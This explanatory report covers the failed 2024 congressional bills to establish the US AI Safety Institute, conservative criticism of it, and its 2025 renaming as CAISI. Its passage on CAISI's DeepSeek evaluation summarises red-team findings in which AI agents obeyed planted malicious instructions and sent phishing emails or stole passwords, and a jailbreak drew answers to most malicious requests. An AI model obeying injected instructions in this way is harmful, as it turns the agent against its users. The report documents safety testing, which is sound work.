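The two bills also dealt differently with companies' fear of sharing information. The Senate bill restricted who could see confidential material, while the House bill restricted what agencies could do with what companies shared. The House approach protected developers worried about regulation more completely, because it covered everything shared for the center's work, confidential or not. It would also have let experts from other agencies take part in testing, which the Senate's access rule seemed to forbid whenever a company marked its model as confidential.

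The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) that the Senate text's section on the AI Safety Institute assigned duties to "the Director" without defining the term. In the testbed section, "Director" meant the head of the National Science Foundation. The group presumed that the sponsors meant NIST's director, which is the natural reading for a provision inside the NIST Act, but it recommended clarifying the point.

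### Where the bills stood at the election

In early August, DLA Piper warned that the Senate had little floor time left before the election. When Congress left to campaign in late September, the Senate had taken no further action on its bill since the committee vote of 31 July. Cantwell did not file the committee's version with the full Senate until 18 December.

The House bill started later but moved faster. The American Institute of Physics page *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors and no action after the committee vote of 11 September. So neither chamber had voted on either bill, and with only the lame-duck session left, they still had to agree on a single text, including what to call the office.

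## Why did the bills fail at the end of 2024?

Both bills expired without a floor vote when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The best-documented cause is opposition from a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, who kept the Senate bill out of the yearly defense bill. The November election strengthened their bargaining position, because Republicans would control both chambers within weeks. Scarce floor time, competing AI bills and differences between the two texts probably mattered much less.

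### The campaign for a permanent institute

Supporters began lobbying before the Senate markup. On 29 July 2024, more than 45 companies, universities and other organizations asked committee leaders in a letter to authorize the institute, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group headed by Eric Gastfriend, organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies.

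On 21 October, ITI and ARI (2024) sent the party leaders of both chambers a second letter, with 66 signatories including themselves. Most of the leading American AI developers signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did chipmakers such as AMD and Intel, the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and groups that campaign for stronger AI safeguards, including the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

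The signatories wanted Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year. They named both bills without choosing between them and urged the two chambers to agree on a final text. They described an institute with the resources to do research and to test models before release, which was more than either bill offered.

Their main argument was that other countries were setting up their own safety institutes, and the United States could either lead that work or "risk letting other countries write the rules". They also wanted "much needed certainty" about NIST's role.

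Companies also had a commercial reason for their support. Supporters quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee before the July markup called the institute's safety tools "the foundation for widespread adoption of the technology", meaning that customers would buy more AI if they trusted it. Many of the October signatories, such as Accenture, Intuit and the National Retail Federation, were not known for building frontier models, and they probably wanted a credible outside body to test the models they used.

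### The defense bill

The NDAA for fiscal 2025 was the most promising way to pass the legislation. On 20 September 2024 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Democrat Jack Reed and Republican Roger Wicker, filed a package of 93 amendments, some of them on AI, to negotiate with the House after the election. According to *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, the amendments had support from both parties, from Senate leaders and from the committees responsible for each subject. The committee responsible for NIST was Senate Commerce, where Cruz was the senior Republican.

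Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, were negotiating a separate package of AI bills for the lame-duck session. On election day, 5 November, Axios (2024) cited a source who said the talks were going well, and listed the Future of AI Innovation Act among the research bills that Congress would try to pass.

Some sponsors stayed hopeful after the election. In NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Obernolte said he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move", in the defense bill or some other way. Lieu saw "a reasonable shot". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was more doubtful because he thought Republicans would reject anything that might cost money or look like regulation.

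The Senate bill also had influential sponsors. Wicker, one of the defense bill's main negotiators, had been a sponsor since the summer. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, joined in November, and Congress's final list of sponsors also includes Schumer. By December the bill had four Republican sponsors, four Democrats and an independent.

Even so, the final defense bill, released on 7 December, authorized neither version of the institute. Axios (2024) reported that the Schumer-Johnson package had not materialized. Negotiators had also left out bills to renew the national quantum research program and to authorize the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The AI provisions they included mostly concerned defense. One established an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within the National Security Agency, so the negotiators were willing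 to put an AI office into law if it served national security.

Axios (2024) reported on 12 December that a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures, such as the Future of AI Innovation Act, out of must-pass legislation. Cruz said he saw these bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. In 2026 Axios again attributed the act's absence from the defense bill to opposition from Cruz and a few other Republicans.

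Schumer gave the other account on the Senate floor on 10 December (Congressional Record, 2024). He said he and Johnson had agreed that committees should keep working to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations" after the election. He praised Young and Rounds and blamed a small number of their Republican colleagues, but did not name those colleagues or any particular bill.

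The two accounts are consistent but incomplete. Schumer had an obvious reason to blame the other party, and Axios did not name the other Republicans who objected. Neither account describes the institute's removal from the negotiations. But Akin's description of the September package suggests how a few senators could have had so much influence. If negotiators wanted agreement from both parties on the responsible committee, an objection from Cruz would have been hard to overcome, however many other Republicans supported the bill.

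### The December spending bill

The next opportunity was a bill to keep the government open after 20 December. On 17 December, congressional leaders released a 1,547-page version that included many unrelated measures. Its table of contents (U.S. Congress, 2024) lists 17 titles in the commerce division, on subjects from hotel fees to music tourism, but none of them authorized the institute.

This version failed within two days, after Elon Musk and then President-elect Trump attacked it. Republican leaders wrote a shorter replacement without the technology measures, as Axios (2024) reported on 19 December. That version failed too, and Congress passed a third that also left out the technology measures.

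The institute's bill was already missing from the first version, so Musk's campaign did not cause it to fail. The reason it was missing is less clear than in the case of the defense bill. Axios (2024) reported that sponsors had fought to include more AI bills but that Congress had little interest in ambitious legislation before Republicans took over. It did not report whether anyone had proposed adding the institute's bill.

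The measures included in the first version suggest that Cruz's support was valuable. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation* lists three of his own, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which would make platforms remove sexual images, real or AI-generated, published without the subject's consent. Another measure, on supply chains, came from Cantwell and Blackburn, both sponsors of the institute's bill. So leaders had not given up on technology legislation, and Cruz was willing to let some of Cantwell's bills through.

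### Unanimous consent

The Senate could also have passed the bill on its own by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection can block such a request. In September, Cruz tried to pass one of his own bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, this way. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked it, though Cruz said that the other 99 senators had no objection (Congressional Record, 2024).

Cruz then asked the Senate to pass eight bills together, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Booker objected again. Cruz said he had negotiated the package with the majority leader and that it consisted of bills the Commerce Committee had approved. The package did not include the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the committee had approved eight weeks earlier. Cruz did not explain why, though he had opposed the bill at the markup.

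Congress's official history of the bill records no attempt to pass it on the floor. Cantwell's delay in filing the committee's version was probably not decisive, because senators can agree to take up a bill that a committee has not yet reported. Cruz asked the Senate to do this in September for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The sponsors may have tested support for the bill. Party leaders usually ask senators privately whether they object before anyone makes a request on the floor, and a private objection leaves no public record. The sponsors would have had good reason to expect an objection, given what Cruz had said about the institute.

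### Did the election decide it?

The timing suggests that the election mattered a great deal. Talks were reportedly going well on election day, 5 November, but had produced nothing a month later, and Schumer blamed the Republican response to the election result. A week after the election, Axios (2024) pointed out that Republicans had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait until they controlled Congress.

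The election alone cannot explain why the bill failed. Cruz had opposed it since July, and Republicans such as Obernolte and Rounds still supported it after their party won. More plausibly, the result left the bill's opponents with little to lose by delaying, because they now knew they would not have to bargain with a Democratic Senate for the next two years.

Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI order could have helped or hurt the bills. It gave supporters a reason to hurry, since the institute was closely associated with the order. It also gave Republicans a reason not to write a Biden-era office into law weeks before their own president took over. Cruz's explanation for opposing the bills is consistent with the promise having hurt them, but its influence is still an inference, since Schumer's speech did not mention it and no account described here includes a request from Trump's team that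 senators drop the bill.

Cruz's coming chairmanship is another partly documented factor. His opposition is on record, but he already had influence as the committee's senior Republican, so the coming promotion may have added little. In July, according to Axios, no other senator backed his most drastic proposal, an amendment to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and similar policies. He had much more power in the year-end negotiations, where leaders wanted agreement and had no time to overcome objections. The prospect of his chairmanship may have made colleagues more reluctant to cross him, but that is speculation.

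### Two texts, little time and many other bills

The House and Senate bills differed in name, funding and rules on companies' information, and supporters knew that Congress would have to reconcile them. The hardest provisions to reconcile would probably have been the House bill's ban on using companies' information to regulate them, which the Future of Life Institute called "highly risky", and the Senate bill's directive on race, sex and AI.

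There is no direct evidence that these differences stopped the legislation, and the sponsors seemed ready to compromise. Young said in December that he was "happy to call it something else" and to edit the text to meet anyone's concerns. An industry source told Axios in November that the Senate Commerce Committee had not produced any language for the quantum research bill that could be reconciled with the House's, but Axios did not report a similar problem with the institute.

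Floor time was short. As of 12 November, only 24 legislative days remained, and Senate Democrats wanted to use them to confirm as many of Biden's judges as possible. This helps explain why Schumer did not spend days overcoming a Republican objection to a bill he sponsored, but not why the institute was missing from the defense and spending bills, which Congress was going to debate anyway.

Competition from other AI bills is a weak explanation, because most of those bills failed too. Congress did not pass the bill on the National AI Research Resource or the Senate bills on auditing and testing AI systems. The law firm Mintz (2024) wrote that the AI provisions in the defense bill were the first that the 118th Congress passed, and probably the only ones. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that Cantwell said at a May 2025 hearing that a group of bills from her committee, including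 this one, "kind of got stuck in the lame duck". If the bills hurt one another, they probably did so by dividing the attention of the few people negotiating the year-end packages.

### What the House task force recommended

The House's bipartisan AI task force published its final report on 17 December. Its leaders, Obernolte and Lieu, were also the main sponsors of the House bill, and Obernolte had told NOTUS that putting the institute into law was one of his priorities.

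The report contains 66 findings and 85 recommendations, according to ANSI's summary, *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024). ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, highlighted the report's long discussion of standards. The task force recommended that Congress support NIST in developing guidelines for the federal government's own AI systems, according to the Professional Services Council's *Bipartisan House Task Force Releases AI Report*. *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report*, a summary by the Center for AI Policy, which signed the October letter, also lists support for NIST in developing AI standards and putting them into practice.

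These recommendations favored a larger role for NIST, but Congress could follow them without establishing the institute in law. When Obernolte announced a new codification bill in 2026, however, he presented it as building on the task force's work, according to MeriTalk.

The report came too late to help the 2024 bills. Negotiators had finished the defense bill ten days earlier, and congressional leaders released their first spending bill, which left out the institute, on the same day as the report.

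## What do conservative critics object to, and what do supporters answer?

Conservative critics argue that the office will grow into a regulator, bring political views into technical standards, serve the companies it tests and import European rules. Supporters answer mainly that its work is voluntary and that the United States needs its own tests to stay ahead of China. The office has not yet become a regulator, but the critics had better grounds for some other complaints, especially about NIST's guidance on bias and misinformation. Republicans are divided over the office, and several have sponsored bills to establish it in law.

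### Will a testing office become a regulator?

At the July 2024 markup, Cruz, the most influential critic, called the day's bills the first steps toward a European model of AI policy. His prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, describe a choice between that model, with officials "micro-managing" AI companies, and the freedom he credited for the American technology boom.

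In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, Cruz wrote that people expected the institute's draft voluntary guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models to act as "a regulatory framework" for companies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Voluntary guidance can have this effect without any new law if, for example, an agency requires contractors to follow it or a court treats it as the normal standard of care.

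Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first White House, wrote in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) that Congress had neither authorized the AI Safety Institute nor appropriated money for it, and that the institute had too little accountability for its ambitions.

Supporters reply that the office cannot regulate anyone and that they are not asking for it to. Cantwell described its guidelines as voluntary when she defended her bill, and both 2024 bills ruled out new enforcement powers. Raimondo told an international meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 that the institute was "not in the business of stifling innovation", according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

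Winfree's legal argument is weak, because NIST's general powers cover the institute's work. His claim about money is also hard to reconcile with Schumer's announcement seven months earlier that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute. If the problem is that Congress never approved the office, a codifying bill would solve it. Winfree still opposed codification because he thought the industry had captured the institute.

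Some people who share Cruz's worry want a statute for that reason. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a National Taxpayers Union Foundation letter to a House subcommittee, Ryan Nabil warned that technical programs could drift into "de facto regulatory or enforcement roles". He thought the risk was greatest when test results had real consequences for companies. He wanted Congress to separate testing from enforcement in law and to provide a way to correct mistakes.

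In three years the office has issued no binding rules and blocked no models. Other parts of the government have come closer to what Cruz predicted. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had apparently run tests days earlier, but that its findings had little influence on the outcome. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that administration officials had considered mandatory review of new models, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs.

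The pressure to regulate therefore came mostly from alarm about what the new models could do, not from the testing office trying to expand. Congress could still give the office a larger role. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the office license the auditors of frontier developers, which is much closer to the future Cruz described.

### Bias and speech

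Some Republicans complain about "woke AI," meaning systems they believe developers have designed to favor left-wing ideas. Cruz argued that government safety standards would make this worse. His letter to Garland cited NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the agency's risk framework that helps developers reduce risks such as disinformation and hate speech. He wrote that the federal cybersecurity agency had used the same concerns to justify censoring Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic. On this view, officials who can define false or hateful output as a safety failure gain influence over what people can read and write with AI.

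Lutnick made a similar claim when he renamed the office in 2025, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

The bill's sponsors mostly tried to avoid this argument. Their substitute cut most references to safety, and Young later offered to change the institute's name. They could have answered that the Generative AI Profile was voluntary and not the institute's work. The institute's own draft guidance dealt with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make weapons. Neither Cruz's letter nor Winfree's article gives an example of the institute telling a company to suppress lawful speech.

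Cruz was right, though, that NIST's broader guidance asked developers to manage bias and misinformation. Americans disagree along party lines about what counts as either. The Trump administration has since directed NIST to revise its risk framework. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, praised that decision before a House subcommittee in January 2026, ArcaMax reported.

The office's work still involves politics under the new administration. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Many Americans would find that test more acceptable than one for hate speech, but it also requires government staff to decide which political statements are misleading.

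### Effective altruism and the appointments of 2024

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked to make language models behave as intended, and had helped develop the now standard method of training them on human ratings. He had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

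At least two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that the choice had come directly from Raimondo, and one said that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process. Staff reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity. Winfree later quoted Christiano's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that would leave most people dead, and wrote that such "apocalyptic thinking" had entered government.

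In an earlier dispute, House Science Committee members from both parties criticized NIST in December 2023 for planning research grants related to the institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat linked to effective altruism and to technology billionaires.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. He also thought the order's tight deadlines justified quick hiring. But he understood the scientists' unease about measuring "hypothetical risks", and said Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would drive out NIST's best people. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway. It called its new leaders "the best in their fields", according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer'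 To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

The feared exodus does not seem to have happened. Winfree, who was looking for reasons to close the institute, mentioned no resignations seven months later. In July 2026 Christiano was still head of AI safety, under a Republican administration, and Transformer wrote that many people thought the office had some of the best technical talent in Washington. Critics may discount that praise because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism.

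Christiano's beliefs would be unlikely to change the result of a well-designed test, because a model either breaks into the practice network or does not, but they could affect which dangers the office chooses to test for. According to VentureBeat, critics of effective altruism wanted more attention to present harms such as bias and misinformation. Cruz objected to government work on those subjects, so the institute could not have satisfied both.

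Cruz also complained that AI companies "systematically place former employees inside the government". The Trump administration acted on a similar concern in April 2026, when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after choosing him to run CAISI. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A ban on such hires would exclude most people who know how to test frontier models, since they learned it at the companies that build them.

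### Do the largest developers benefit?

Cruz argued that regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, was happening in AI. In his account, large developers first exaggerate the dangers of their products, then their former employees help write the government's rules, and the companies applaud the result. He predicted that this would protect "large, powerful, incumbent companies from competition" while innovation moved to China.

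Winfree saw the October 2024 letter from technology companies as proof that they were "maneuvering to choose their own regulators". He also wrote that the companies wanted Congress to give the institute power to regulate them, but ITI and ARI had asked for a legal basis and resources.

Lobbyists wanted a federal testing protocol, which would make AI companies look more legitimate and still let them operate as they liked, according to Government Technology. Companies would gain that legitimacy even if the office never regulated anyone. A developer could cite a government test as evidence that its model is safe, though the test covers only some risks.

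But some of the letter's signatories buy AI or want stricter rules for developers. When layoffs threatened the institute in February 2025, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

The capture Cruz described would require the office to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Voluntary tests impose no legal burden on startups, but they might still hurt them if customers began to expect a government evaluation and the office had time to test only the largest companies' models. Neither Cruz nor Winfree identified a company that had lost business this way, and it is too early to know whether any will.

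Membership has also broadened. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined the early work on guidelines, while Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not. But xAI signed a testing agreement in 2026.

If the office gives its findings only to the developer, outsiders cannot tell whether it was too lenient, which makes capture harder to rule out. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a related point in a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish again. He argued that open findings help the entire research community (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

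### Foreign influence

Cruz's letter to Garland was mainly about foreign influence. He asked for records on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. He argued that US law required the nonprofit to register as a foreign agent because its staff had lobbied in Washington. The nonprofit belonged to the US institute's consortium, and the US institute's draft guidance on misuse cited it several times.

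Cruz argued that these contacts would bring European restrictions, including controls on speech, to the United States. He noted that the EU had already used its technology laws against Musk's platform X. He also complained that the Biden administration had not shown Congress its April 2024 agreement with Britain on testing AI models. The nonprofit told Reuters it was aware of Cruz's request. Concern about foreign influence continued into 2026, when Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked nonprofits and state-backed propaganda, his office said.

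Supporters answer, as ITI and ARI did, that other countries might write the rules instead. Cruz evidently agreed that the US should help shape standards. In his markup speech he praised a bill by Blackburn and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies. But he did not trust the Biden administration to do the shaping.

Cruz's letter also called the British institute a regulator, although it has no direct regulatory powers. Its agreement with the United States covered how to test models, not what companies may release. The United States has not adopted anything like the EU's AI Act since then. His objection to secrecy was stronger, since Congress can hardly oversee an agreement it has not seen.

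British testers have gained influence over American models without help from CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. Closing CAISI would not stop American companies from working with the British institute, and it would leave the US government more dependent on the British institute's findings.

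### Could another agency do the work?

NIST scientists had studied machine learning and language processing for decades before ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. One could reasonably ask why NIST's laboratories need a separate office. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more expertise in cyberattacks than NIST, and it has staff who can handle classified information.

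The Trump administration has made this case more through decisions than arguments. In June 2026, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Transformer, some House members have also discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense) because they worried that Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

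Budd answered that the NSA and CAISI should work together. He praised the NSA's expertise but valued CAISI for its good relations with developers and for research that companies could read. The NSA's director decides when to share results from the classified process, so a business choosing between an American and a Chinese model would learn little from it unless the director agreed. The process also covers only cyber abilities, not biological weapons.

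Britain has kept both its AI institute and its National Cyber Security Centre, and the two work together. It is less clear whether NIST's laboratories could replace CAISI, since they have not run the frontier testing program without it. They would need to keep CAISI's specialists, who might prefer to leave.

### Republicans who support the office

Members of Congress are "all over the map" on AI even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Young and Blackburn sponsored the 2024 Senate bill from the start. MeriTalk reported that Young called it "critical to maintaining American leadership in the global race to advance AI". He thought voluntary standards would help American companies and that AI should reflect democratic values. When he and Cantwell revived the bill in 2026, they again presented it as a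 way to keep the US ahead of foreign rivals.

Under both presidents, Obernolte has led the House effort to codify the office. At the January 2026 hearing, he said his planned Great American AI Act would "formalize" the center, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. That June, the House Science Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Brian Babin, advanced Obernolte's narrower bill.

Budd has defended the office's work without asking for a statute. He mainly cited its research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which he said helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Republicans who distrust rules for American companies can easily support that kind of testing.

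Both sides say their position would help the United States compete with China. Cruz thinks government involvement will slow American developers down, while Young and Budd think trusted tests will help those developers win customers. There is little evidence so far that voluntary tests have slowed developers down. Cruz's concern applies more directly to an earlier bill by John Thune of South Dakota, now the Senate's Republican leader. Government Technology reported that Cruz also opposed that bill, which would have had NIST monitor dangerous AI activity and given the Commerce Department power to enforce the rules.

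## Why was the institute renamed in 2025, and how did its mission change?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 as the Trump administration turned from AI safety toward innovation and competition with China. The office continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. It lost its responsibility for social harms such as discrimination and gained new tasks, mainly assessing Chinese models and opposing foreign regulation of American ones.

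### The first months of 2025

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, he left the institute in place without announcing any plans for it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. None of the institute's technical staff were to go with him, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation,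 according to Fortune. The American renaming therefore had a recent precedent.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". The administration was targeting probationary employees across the government. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that these are typically people in their first year or two in a job, including some who have recently been promoted. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new.

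The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, including 42 from the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies but no technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Lutnick, who had just taken office, may have helped limit the cuts. He had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, but there is no direct evidence that he intervened.

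Meanwhile, the administration was changing what it wanted from NIST's research. By April, Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners, according to Whitford (2025) in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

### Why did Lutnick rename the institute instead of closing it?

Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. He complained about censorship and regulation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. The institute had never issued a binding standard, so his promise makes more sense as criticism of Biden's AI policy in general.

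He also justified keeping the office by saying the Commerce Department would use its expertise to understand fast-developing AI systems and find "vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign ones, according to CIO Dive. This was close to what the institute already did, apart from the emphasis on foreign systems.

The old name had become a political problem during the fight over the 2024 bills. Renaming the institute let the administration keep an office that the largest AI companies wanted while breaking publicly with Biden. That is an inference, but it fits the reactions. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the institute, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, complained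 that the administration had "simply rebranded" the institute instead of dismantling it.

Carvao (2025) disagreed with both. In his view, the new name marked a shift in priorities, away from reducing long-term risks and holding companies accountable and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

### The two missions compared

The institute's mission is spread across several documents, mainly the founding announcement of November 2023 and the strategic vision that Raimondo released in May 2024, which is summarized in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) adds detail on the original tasks. NIST's website gives CAISI's mission in a single list of six tasks.

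| | The institute, 2023–2025 | The center, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread safe practices | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks to test for | Safety and trustworthiness of advanced AI in general | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
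| Guidance | Standards and best practices for safety, security and testing | Best practices for security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Social harms | Reduce algorithmic discrimination, protect privacy, authenticate AI-generated content | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Assess their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and use for foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of AI safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensure US "dominance" of international standards |

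The clearest deletion is social harms. The center is no longer assigned work on discrimination or privacy, although the list doesn't forbid it and NIST's other laboratories can still do it.

The loss of broad safety research is harder to measure. The 2024 vision rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The 2025 list does not contain the word "safety" and refers to "security" instead. Security usually means protection against people who intend harm. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer did not want. The center must look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems, but only in those of adversaries.

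The limit to "demonstrable" risks may be a rebuke to people who worry about speculative ones, though the bipartisan House bill of 2024 had also required research on "demonstrable safety risks". Because the words "such as" introduce the list of three risks, the center can test for other dangers too.

The center's testing role changed very little. It still leads the government's unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee in June that the center would stay inside NIST and work regularly with the agency's other AI programs.

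### What the AI Action Plan added

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, its overall strategy for AI. The plan directed CAISI to do research on frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST says the plan also directed the center to work with leading American developers.

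NIST describes several other tasks in nearly the same words as Lutnick's list, such as comparing American and adversary systems and tracking the adoption of foreign models. The instruction to publish mattered more, because no statute requires the center to release its test results. But the administration can disregard such a plan whenever it wants, and the center stopped publishing for a time in 2026.

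### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first time a government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones.

The center tested three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies. The main findings were:

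- **Performance:** The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- **Cost:** GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** In a simulated environment, testers planted malicious instructions for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.
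- **Jailbreaking:** With a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates", but according to MeriTalk, the center called the results preliminary, warned that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and did not claim that any model was better overall.

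The scores support the center's caution. This table shows the percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks. The figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later report on another Chinese model.

| | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
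| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 clearly outperformed DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek's model did better than Opus 4 in mathematics and about as well in science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with downloadable weights, on everything except the two hacking tests.

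### What critics said about the method

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political "hit piece." He objected that outsiders could not check its private benchmarks, that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that it had compared DeepSeek with heavily safeguarded commercial products instead of other open models. He also pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors (hidden ways to control a model). Users of DeepSeek's app send data to China, but a company that runs the model's weights on its own computers does not.

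Hartford was wrong about the open models, since gpt-oss is an open model. His point about bias is a fair description of the test, though the center's instructions mention only foreign influence. The jailbreaking result matters less than it seems for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who hosts one can remove its safeguards. CAISI later acknowledged this in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

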